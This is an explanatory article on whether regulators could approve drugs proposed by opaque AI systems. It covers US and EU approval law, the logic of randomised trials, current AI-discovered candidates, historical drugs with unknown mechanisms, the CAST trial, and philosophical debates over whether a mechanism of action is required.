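# Regulatory approval of treatments whose rationale only an AI system understands

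## What approval requires and what an AI system can leave unexplained

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a public authority must judge that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that judgment. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and the European Commission decides. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for medicines, which raises the question of whether regulators could approve a treatment that an AI system had proposed and trials had shown to work, if no human could say why the system chose it or how the treatment acts in the body.

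A treatment has an opaque rationale when the reasons for it are held in an AI system in a form no human can state and check. This is different from an unknown mechanism of action, which is the chain of biological events by which a treatment produces its effect. Chemists may know exactly why they made a molecule and still be wrong about what it does in a patient. Ordinary laboratory work may also show that a molecule from an inscrutable model acts in a familiar way. Some people think good results in patients are enough for approval, while others think regulators need a mechanism or must examine the AI system itself. Fully unexplained treatments are so far mostly hypothetical, because the leading drugs from AI-assisted research all act on a protein that scientists can name.

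### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A candidate medicine is first tested in the laboratory and in animals. In the US, the sponsor (the company or institution developing the drug) then sends FDA the test reports, the design of the first human trial, and information on the drug's chemistry and manufacture. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives this material. The agency can stop it with a "clinical hold" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants, taking into account what is known about the drug, among other factors. Toxicologists who do not know what a molecule acts on have less idea which organs to watch, so an unexplained candidate could have difficulty at this stage, years before its effectiveness is assessed.

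Human testing usually runs through three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, an online list of drugs made with AI, reproduces the FDA's typical figures for them. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people over several months, and about 70% of drugs move on to phase 2. There, up to several hundred patients take the drug to give a first indication of whether it works and what side effects it has, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and 25% to 30% of drugs pass. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Presumably most of the drugs that fail also had a rationale that persuaded their sponsors, which is a reason not to put much trust in a rationale alone, whether it came from a person or a machine.

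A late-stage trial is convincing because it compares patients who receive the drug with a control group. Patients often get better on their own, or feel better because they expect to, and doctors who hope for a result tend to see it. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for industry, describes the controlled trial as the way to distinguish the drug's effect from these other influences. Trials commonly assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor investigators know who receives which. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause, even if no one knows how it works.

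The sponsor then files an application with full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, a list of components, a statement of composition, a description of how and where the sponsor makes the drug, any samples FDA asks for, and the proposed labeling. FDA has 180 days to act, or longer if the applicant agrees. FDA notes that all drugs have adverse effects, so calling one safe means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

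The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) gives EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use 210 days to deliver an opinion, not counting the time an applicant takes to answer questions. The European Commission then drafts a decision, receives comments from member states, and adopts the final version. It must explain in detail any departure from the agency's opinion.

Regulators continue to supervise a drug once it is on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists FDA's tasks at this stage, including adverse event reports, surveillance, further studies and label changes. FDA can withdraw an approval if new information shows that the drug is unsafe or that substantial evidence of its effect is lacking. An EU authorisation normally lasts five years at first. The Commission can then renew it, usually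 without a time limit, after EMA re-evaluates the balance of risk and benefit.

### The legal tests

The American test for approval is in section 505(d) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA must refuse an application if the safety tests are inadequate, show the drug to be unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. It must also refuse if the manufacturing methods cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity, if the patent information is missing, or if the labeling is false or misleading. The remaining ground for refusal is "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect its sponsor claims.

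The U.S. Code defines substantial evidence as "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Qualified experts must carry out these investigations, and such experts must be able to conclude from them, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will have the claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. FDA may also accept one such investigation together with confirmatory evidence that supports it. A different statute covers antibodies, vaccines and other biological products and requires them to be "safe, pure, and potent", but FDA has long taken potency to include effectiveness and generally expects substantial evidence for these products too.

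These conditions do not include a known mechanism of action. Congress framed the test around the drug's effect, so a sponsor could in principle meet every part of it while admitting that it does not know how the drug produces that effect. A reviewer might still press for an explanation on two grounds. Safety tests must use "all methods reasonably applicable", and FDA could argue that for a given drug these include laboratory studies of what the drug acts on. The words "fairly and responsibly" also leave room for an expert to distrust a surprising trial result that lacks a biological explanation. On either reading, the need for a mechanism would be a scientific judgement about one drug rather than a statutory requirement for all drugs.

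In its draft guidance, FDA counts early work on a drug's mechanism as one factor in judging, before the main trial starts, how likely the drug is to be effective. The agency warns that when scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's mechanism, a single trial at the usual level of statistical significance may not protect well enough against a false positive. An unexplained drug can therefore need stronger evidence, though FDA does not rule out approving it.

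European law is similar. Under Article 12 of the 2004 regulation, an application fails if the applicant has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated the quality, safety or efficacy" of the product. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) includes insufficiently substantiated efficacy and an unfavourable balance of risk and benefit among its grounds for refusal. None of these grounds refers to a mechanism. The 2004 regulation does refer to biological understanding elsewhere, allowing EMA to order a new efficacy study after approval when "the understanding of the disease" indicates that earlier evaluations might need significant revision.

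The EU is about to replace both laws. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the European paediatric research organisation EPTRI, the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, and the new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most provisions apply only from December 2028, so a company that applies before then still faces the existing test. That test seems likely to survive. In the Council of the European Union's text of the new directive (2026), the opening recital states as a fundamental principle that medicines are authorised only if they have a positive benefit-risk balance after assessment of quality, safety and efficacy. A recital explains a law and is not binding by itself, but this one gives no sign of a new requirement to explain how a medicine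 works.

### Three ways for a treatment to be opaque

Discussions of "black box" medicine often mix up three situations in which an AI system leaves different things unexplained.

In the simplest case, an AI system proposes a molecule, which is a fixed product. Chemists can determine its structure, a factory can make it to a specification, and every patient in a trial can receive the same substance. The sponsor can supply everything an FDA application calls for. The sponsor may not know why the system picked this candidate over others, and perhaps not how the candidate acts either. Laboratory work can establish how it acts without anyone looking inside the model. The reason for the system's choice may never be known, but it matters less as evidence from patients builds up, because a randomised comparison between the drug and a placebo does not depend on the model's reasoning. If the model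 was wrong, the trial has a good chance of exposing the error.

The problem is different when the AI system keeps choosing treatments after approval. It then applies a treatment policy, a rule that maps a patient's data to a treatment or dose. Software might set each day's dose from blood tests, or choose the contents of a cancer vaccine for one person's tumour. The reason a particular patient receives a particular treatment is then unknown. A trial can show that patients under the policy do better on average than patients under usual care, without showing that any particular recommendation is sound. Such a product also fits awkwardly into the American application. If the product differs from patient to patient, the sponsor has no single composition to state. If only the dose differs, the sponsor can state the composition, but the conditions of use on the label depend on an unexplained rule.

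In the remaining situation, the drug may work by a mechanism that pharmacologists have known for decades, but the evidence relies on an AI model, and no one knows how the model arrived at its results. The model might read the scans that determine whether tumours shrank, or estimate how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. This affects the legal standard more directly than an opaque discovery does, because one feature of an adequate and well-controlled trial is a reliable way of assessing each participant's response.

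Regulators have practical experience with AI in drug submissions. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug center handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. That figure covers uses from animal studies to manufacturing, so it does not show how often an AI model produced the central evidence that a drug works. In 2025 FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. That description does not cover a model that only suggested a molecule and whose output the sponsor never offers as evidence.

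These differences matter when judging AI-made treatments by their outcomes. For a fixed product, outcomes are an independent check on the AI system. For a treatment policy, they support the policy as tested in the trial, and a later change to the software or to the kind of patient could weaken that support. If an AI model measured or estimated the outcomes, using them to justify the treatment is circular until someone has compared the model's results with measurements obtained in another way. AI systems could also find the drug, set the dose and score the scans for a single treatment, which would leave a regulator with little evidence that did not depend on a model.

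The limiting case is a fixed product whose mechanism is unknown and whose selection by the AI system cannot be explained. Suppose a model trained on millions of images of diseased cells proposes a compound. Animals and then patients improve on it, but laboratories fail to find what it binds to, and the model's developers cannot extract a testable reason for the choice. The American and European grounds for refusal do not explicitly rule out such a compound, though reviewers might still find the evidence for it insufficient.

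### How far real candidates are from the limiting case

Rentosertib comes closest among the prominent candidates. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses generative AI to find drugs, developed the pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It blocks TNIK, an enzyme involved in signalling inside cells. Xu and colleagues published its phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 and attribute both the target and the molecule to generative AI. One lead investigator has said that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The trial enrolled 71 patients for 12 weeks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small because the patients were split between placebo and more than one dose, and 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease. The phase 3 trial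 treated its first patient in September 2026. It is designed to compare the drug with placebo over a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, with main results expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

Even in this case, people can examine most of the rationale. The AI system supplied a hypothesis that people had not thought of, which is that blocking the enzyme TNIK slows scarring. Any well-equipped laboratory can test this in cells or in animals that lack the enzyme, regardless of how the software arrived at TNIK.

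Zasocitinib is much nearer to approval and further from the limiting case. It is a pill for moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and Takeda is bringing it to market. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of patients who took the drug in two phase 3 trials had clear or nearly clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those who took a placebo. Takeda announced in September 2026 that the FDA had accepted the application for priority review, and a decision is due in the first quarter of 2027. The EMA is also reviewing the drug. Software's role in finding the molecule hardly bears on whether the drug works, because the differences in the trials are so large and the target is familiar.

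GB-0895, from Generate Biomedicines, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would receive by injection every six months. It attaches to TSLP, a protein that helps set off inflammation in the airways. The company says the antibody was "optimized using AI" for tight binding, a longer life in the body and high specificity, all of which a laboratory can measure directly. Two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, should produce results between late 2028 and early 2029.

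People in the industry disagree about whether to call such drugs "AI-discovered". AI can help to find a target, design a molecule or predict how the molecule will behave, and according to AIAIAI.FYI there is no agreed threshold for how much of this earns the label. To find zasocitinib, which it identified in 2020, Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning, aiming at a target that biologists already knew. Peter Tummino, the company's president of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for it. The dispute is partly about marketing, but it also matters for regulation, because the label covers drugs for which software sped up a search that chemists understood throughout. These drugs raise no problem of opacity, so the number of "AI-discovered" drugs in trials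 is a poor guide to how soon an unexplained one will reach a regulator.

No drug discovered or designed by AI, by either a strict or a loose definition, had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI's editors last checked their list on 18 November 2026. Some candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that got no further than an early-stage trial. Bilodeau also notes that the better results of AI-derived drugs in phase 1 may not continue in later phases.

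## The view that good outcomes are enough

Some people hold that once a regulator has good evidence from patients, it does not matter where the idea for a treatment came from. For example, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the developers of flecainide, a drug for disturbed heart rhythms, set out in 1966 to make an anaesthetic, and that the FDA approved the drug in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat. The original plan did not affect whether the drug controlled the heartbeat. On this view, an AI system's unexplained proposal is likewise only a suggestion until a trial supports it.

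In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls a closely related position the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using an opaque AI system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. Holm, like most authors in this debate, is writing about software that advises doctors, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to drug approval.

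This view still requires strong clinical evidence. *AI in Medicine* (2026), a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that regulators should require a randomised trial whenever nothing else can settle the uncertainty, and that sponsors should not be able to hide weak clinical evidence behind sophisticated mathematics. Under this view, the source of an idea should not count for or against a drug, so an AI system's confidence is not a reason to approve it.

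### Why a randomised trial does not need a theory

Suppose 1,000 people with a disease join a trial of a pill that no one can explain. Each person would have outcome Y(1) if they took the pill and Y(0) if they took a placebo. The pill's effect on that person is Y(1) minus Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person takes only one or the other. Investigators therefore estimate the average effect across everyone in the trial, which is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0).

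Outside a trial, comparing people who take a drug with people who do not can give the wrong answer about whether the drug works. Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024), in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, describe carers who give a drug only to very sick patients and withhold it from those who would recover anyway. The untreated patients could then do better than the treated ones even if the drug helped everyone who took it.

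Random assignment removes this problem. A coin toss has no connection with a patient's age, genes or severity of illness, or with anything else about the patient, including things no one has thought to measure. The people who get the pill are therefore a random sample of everyone in the trial, and so are the people who get the placebo. If T is 1 for the pill and 0 for the placebo, and E stands for the expected average, then

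E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side is the difference that investigators can measure between the two groups, and the right side is the average effect of the pill. Neither side has a term for how the pill works or who proposed it.

Chance may still put healthier people in one group. But the investigators know the odds of the coin toss, so they can calculate, again without relying on biology, how often a difference as large as the one they saw would arise if the pill did nothing.

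Randomisation makes the groups comparable only at the start. After that, the placebo and blinding (hiding who gets the pill and who gets the placebo) stop doctors from looking after one group more attentively and patients from feeling better because they know they have the pill. If both measures work, the pill's contents are the only systematic difference left between the groups. But these measures are not always possible. Landes and Auker-Howlett point out that no one can blind a comparison of surgery with physiotherapy.

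A successful trial establishes a treatment's average effect on one measured outcome, in the kind of people who enrolled, for as long as the trial lasted. It does not show what another dose would do or whether other patients would benefit, though knowing the treatment's mechanism can help answer those questions. Most trials are also too small and short to reveal rare or late harms.

A proven effect may also be small. Landes and Auker-Howlett argue that the present system, which relies on such trials, regularly approves drugs with disappointingly low effectiveness. They cite figures from IQWiG, the German institute that compares new drugs with standard care. It found a considerable or major added benefit for 54 of 216 drugs, while for 125 the evidence did not prove any added benefit. The 125 drugs may still work, because a drug can beat a placebo and be no better than existing treatment. But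 the figures suggest that anyone who relies on outcomes alone should look at the size of the benefit as well as its statistical significance.

### London's argument and the charge of a double standard

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London published the best-known argument for putting accuracy above explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable, and identified London as the figurehead of one camp and Luciano Floridi as the figurehead of the other. Floridi wants explainability to join autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice as a basic principle of medical ethics for AI. The review found no consensus and no trend towards either side.

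London first considers why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand is reassuring because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. But London argues that medical knowledge of what causes diseases and how drugs act is patchy, and that doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works without knowing why.

Doctors' theories about why treatments work are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. London concludes that in medicine the findings of rigorous tests are frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. An explanation therefore gives less assurance than it seems to, and a rule that favours explainable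 systems over more accurate ones could lead to more deaths.

London wants regulators to limit each opaque system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular uses. London does not want doctors to trust such systems in general, and calls for trials that compare them with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

The argument arguably works better for drugs than for the diagnostic software London had in mind. As London accepts, a program that predicts accurately may rely on associations that reveal nothing about causes, but a randomised trial measures a drug's causal effects. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, an article that advises physicians against straightforward reliance on opaque AI, treats London's point about unexplained drugs as the best objection to its own position.

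A related complaint is that critics hold AI to a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent. They worry that people ask too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the medical example of admitting a patient to intensive care, a decision that often involves intuition or implicit bias that the doctor cannot explain. The article also reports that clinicians seem to become worse at spotting a model's major errors when the model highlights its explanations.

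Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, describes the double standard argument as having two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want more transparency from AI than from humans. Hill rejects the argument. The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true, since people might have good reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard.

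This dispute matters less for a fixed drug than for software that makes decisions about patients. A drug that began as a chemist's hunch can still be approved, and an AI system that proposes a molecule plays the same role as that chemist. Even someone who wants stricter standards for decision-making software could accept this, because the system that proposed the molecule makes no decisions about patients.

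### Drugs that worked before anyone could explain them

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors knew that it relieved pain and fever, but no one knew how until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. These substances promote pain, fever and inflammation, but they also protect the stomach lining, so the discovery also helped explain why aspirin can irritate the stomach.

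Lithium comes closer to the case of an AI system with an opaque rationale, because the original reason for trying it was of little value. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania. He tested this idea by injecting guinea pigs with uric acid, using its lithium salt because it dissolved more easily, and noticed that lithium made the animals placid. In 1949 he reported that it also calmed patients with mania. Controlled trials later confirmed the benefit, and the FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits but have not agreed on which one accounts for its effect on mood.

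Surgeons in Boston who demonstrated ether in 1846 could see that it made patients unconscious, but they had no idea why. Around 1900, researchers noticed that anaesthetics are stronger the more readily they dissolve in oil, and for decades many scientists believed that the drugs worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later experiments suggested that they act on proteins instead, including the receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. Anaesthetists therefore relied on these drugs for a long time while the leading explanation was probably wrong.

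Paracetamol (acetaminophen) went on sale in the United States in 1955. In the 1970s, researchers worked out how an overdose destroys the liver, which led to an effective antidote. Scientists still dispute how an ordinary dose relieves pain. Blackman and Veerapen quote an article that lists paracetamol, the diabetes medicine metformin and many antidepressants among treatments that doctors prescribe to great effect although their mechanisms are partly or entirely unclear.

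These examples vary in how much they support approval based on outcomes. Aspirin, ether and paracetamol came into use before 1962, when Congress first required proof that drugs were effective. They show that doctors have accepted unexplained drugs, but not that a regulator has approved them under that requirement. Lithium is a better precedent, as is metformin, which the FDA approved in 1994. But all of these drugs are successes, and people have forgotten most of the unexplained remedies that did nothing. The examples therefore show that an unexplained drug can work, but not how often this happens.

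American labelling rules allow for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) explains that 21 CFR 201.57 requires a "Mechanism of Action" subsection on the label, in which the manufacturer summarises what is known, from the drug's action on cells to its effect on the whole body. If the mechanism behind the desired effect is unknown, the manufacturer must say so. The current US label for lithium carbonate includes such a statement about how the drug stabilises mood.

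The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) already required a statement on the label when a drug's mode of action was unknown, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, keeps that wording for older drugs. The rule covers only the content of labels, so it gives no sponsor a right to approval, but FDA would have little need for it if a known mechanism were a condition of approval. FDA also tells manufacturers to leave out speculation about untested mechanisms, so a sponsor presumably could not use an AI system's guess to explain on the label how a drug works.

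### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The CAST trial shows how badly a convincing mechanism can mislead. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Doctors knew that survivors with these beats were more likely to die suddenly, presumably from a fatal heart rhythm. Some drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

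According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, 8% to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, about half of them suddenly. Beta-blockers reduced deaths among these patients, but they have many actions besides steadying the heartbeat. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit. The theory survived these results because most of the trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and might have used the wrong drugs or doses.

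In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of 500 patients. The study found that a larger trial was feasible, but was too small to show whether any drug affected deaths. The full trial started in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to randomise 4,400 patients to a placebo or one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the participants as heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them.

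The trial tested the theory under favourable conditions. Before randomisation, each patient tried the drugs to see if any suppressed the extra beats. Of 2,309 patients who had entered this stage by the end of March 1989, 1,727 responded and went on to the randomised comparison. The investigators had therefore confirmed the first part of the mechanism in each of these patients before they tested whether suppressing the beats prolonged life. In that comparison, neither patients nor doctors knew who received a drug and who a placebo.

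In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count covered 1,498 patients, of whom 432 received encainide, 323 flecainide and 743 a matching placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 total deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo after an average of ten months. The table divides these deaths by cause.

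| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. There were 63 deaths in the drug group and 26 in the placebo group. If the drugs had made no difference, about 45 of those 89 deaths would be expected in the drug group. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven in roughly one in 10,000 trials, before adjusting for looking at the results early.

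Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance. The investigators then tested moricizine alone in a second stage. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems, who might have benefited more. They stopped that stage early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

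When the final figures for encainide and flecainide appeared, no one could explain the deaths. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that later authors attribute them to scarred heart muscle and to areas that were still short of blood. Doctors could stop prescribing the drugs to such patients before they had that explanation, because the randomised comparison had shown that the drugs were killing people. It would have shown the same if an AI system had proposed the drugs.

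Defenders of mechanisms can draw a different lesson from CAST. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from the first half of the 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. Researchers who understood the drug more fully might have been less surprised by the trial's result. The trial also could not show how far that result applied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the warning, without direct evidence, to patients with quite different heart conditions.

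CAST also gives those who rely on outcomes a reason to be careful about which outcomes they accept. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement researchers use to predict benefit to the patient instead of measuring it directly. If developers had trained an AI system to find drugs that suppress extra beats, it might well have recommended encainide, and a trial that counted only extra beats would have confirmed the recommendation. A regulator that knows nothing about a drug's mechanism has little basis for trusting a surrogate, so the case for approving an unexplained drug on outcomes is strongest when the trial measures survival or how patients feel and function.

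### How far the comparison with old drugs goes

Critics of London's argument say that an AI system is not much like a drug. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the analogy "misguided". They observe that medicine already requires specialists to understand some of its tools, such as radiography machines, so that they can control how the tools fail. They also doubt that anyone should be content with the existence of unexplained drugs.

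Cinà and colleagues also have a practical objection. They advise caution about starting many trials of tools that no one understands, because trials are slow and expensive and most drugs that enter them fail. An explanation can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins, and the same could be true of molecules. If AI systems proposed thousands of unexplained candidates, sponsors would have to choose among them before there were any patient outcomes to guide the choice. This is a good reason for sponsors to look for mechanisms early, but it does not justify a regulator rejecting a candidate that has already succeeded.

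Stier (2026) argues in *Lost in digitalization* that a drug's mechanism stays the same even when no one knows what it is, whereas an adaptive AI system keeps changing its algorithm as new data arrive. The system that doctors use next year may therefore differ from the one that passed the test. Stier adds that even a locked algorithm, which does not change, may behave unexpectedly if it starts to draw on new kinds of data.

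Software can also fail when its surroundings change. An article that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, the model could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. The article argues that trial results carry over to ordinary practice better for drugs than for such models. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can anticipate this kind of failure if they know how developers trained and tested the model, and that explaining each output would not guarantee that the model works elsewhere.

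Holm's objection concerns the individual patient. In an example Holm takes from other authors, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually accurate but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives, so they cannot properly weigh the decision together. A doctor who prescribes an unexplained pill is in a better position, because the trial gives rates of benefit and harm with and without the pill that the patient can weigh.

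The old drugs had the further advantage of staying the same while outsiders studied them. Aspirin was the same substance in 1971 as in 1899, and doctors and scientists with no stake in its success could buy it and study it. Findings from one country applied to the tablets prescribed in another. Decades of such work gave people grounds for trusting aspirin that did not depend on a theory or on the manufacturer's word. People cannot build up such a record for an AI system that changes every few months and that outsiders may not be able to examine.

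Once the structure of a fixed molecule designed by AI is public, other chemists can make it, laboratories can look for what it binds to, and investigators with no connection to the sponsor can run their own trials. The molecule stays the same even if the developer updates or deletes the AI system. Stier's objection therefore applies to treatments that software keeps choosing or adjusting, but does not apply to this simpler case.

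However, a new molecule will not have decades of study behind it when a regulator has to decide. Psychiatrists had used lithium for about twenty years before FDA approved it, whereas most of the evidence on a new drug comes from its sponsor's own trials over a few years. Flecainide had been approved for four years when CAST revealed its danger to heart attack survivors. Researchers discovered the danger because a public institute had paid for a large trial of drugs already on sale.

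## The view that regulators need a mechanism

After a successful trial, regulators must still decide who may take a drug, at what dose and with which other medicines. Some philosophers and pharmacologists argue that these decisions depend on knowing something about how the drug acts, which a trial of its effects does not usually reveal.

The weak form of this view holds that regulators should weigh mechanistic evidence alongside trials, so an unknown mechanism may count against a drug without ruling out approval. The strong form holds that regulators should approve no drug until scientists understand how it works. Under the strong form, regulators would have kept lithium from patients with mania, and they would have to reject any unexplained treatment from an AI system, however good its trial results.

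The weak claim has many defenders, including the researchers behind the EBM+ programme. The strong claim has few if any in recent writing on drug approval. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, quotes a passage from 1865 that comes closer to it, in which the French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote that scientific medicine could not "stop at remedies empirically given" and had to study by experiment how remedies act. But Bernard was describing the aims of a science, not proposing a rule for licensing drugs, and he was writing almost a century before the US Congress required proof that drugs work.

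### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson published the best-known argument for the weak claim in 2007. According to their thesis, anyone who wants to establish that A causes B in medicine normally has to establish a correlation between A and B, and also the existence of some mechanism that links A to B and can account for the correlation. The correlation must hold after allowing for confounders, which are factors such as age that vary with both A and B. If C stands for all the plausible confounders, the condition is

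P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | not A, C)

This means that among people who are alike in C, the outcome B is either more common or less common in those who have A than in those who don't. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as a blood clot that forms because a doctor failed to treat someone, where no physical process links the missing treatment to the clot.

The argument for requiring a mechanism is that a correlation between a treatment and an outcome can have explanations other than cause and effect, such as chance, bias, or investigators measuring so many outcomes that one was bound to differ. If the treatment does cause the outcome, some process in the body must lead from one to the other, so evidence of such a process helps to rule out the other explanations.

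Investigators have to establish that a mechanism exists, but they do not have to know its details. This matters for a common objection, made by the philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick, that doctors accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation on the strength of clinical studies while the mechanisms were unknown. Williamson doubts that clinical studies alone established all of these treatments, but accepts that they can sometimes be enough. If several large, independent and well-run trials all find a big effect, then chance, bias and confounding are poor explanations for it. Unless something else suggests that a mechanism is lacking, the most likely explanation is that one exists, even though the trials do not show how it works.

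This reply reconciles the thesis with Howick's examples, but it also means that an unexplained drug from an AI system could satisfy the thesis with enough good trials. Williamson adds that studies very rarely meet all of these conditions, so laboratory evidence is usually needed too.

Williamson also argues that knowledge of mechanisms can override a randomised trial. In 2001 Leibovici reported, tongue in cheek, that patients with bloodstream infections in the 1990s had left hospital sooner if someone prayed for them in 2000, years after they had recovered or died. The trial was large and randomised, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion, because established science offers no way for a prayer to affect the past. A molecule that patients swallow, however, reaches their blood and could act there in thousands of ways, so failing to find its mechanism is not evidence that it has none.

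The thesis is also about when a causal claim is established. For Williamson, this means people can be confident both that the claim is true and that later evidence will not overturn it. Williamson accepts that it can be right to act sooner if a treatment costs little or if leaving people untreated would be very harmful. So someone could think a drug's effect is not yet established in this sense and still favour giving it to patients who would otherwise die.

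EBM+ applies the thesis to medical practice. The name refers to evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s and ranks evidence by the type of study it comes from. Randomised trials and reviews of them usually rank at the top, and reasoning from mechanisms at or near the bottom. In *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues provide checklists for judging laboratory and other mechanistic studies as systematically as reviewers judge trials. Michael Rawlins, who chaired the UK medicines regulator at the time, wrote the foreword and called the book a "wake-up call" to evidence-based medicine. Supporters now call the underlying theory evidential pluralism. The University of Kent's *Evidential Pluralism*, a short statement of the theory, describes it as requiring scrutiny of both kinds of study "where available", which is again the weak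 claim.

### What regulators use mechanisms for

Drug approval is a hard case for EBM+ because sponsors almost always have randomised trials to submit. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018) argue in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* that regulators still rely on mechanisms throughout their work, often without acknowledging it.

Evidence for a mechanism shows that it exists or how it works, while evidence from a mechanism uses an established mechanism to reach a further conclusion. For example, experiments showing that warfarin interferes with blood clotting are evidence for a mechanism. A pharmacologist who concludes from this that too much warfarin will cause bleeding is using evidence from that mechanism. A good trial of an unexplained drug provides evidence that a mechanism exists, since something must connect the drug to the recovery. But it gives a regulator almost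 no evidence from a mechanism, because nobody can use a process they cannot describe to predict what will happen in other patients.

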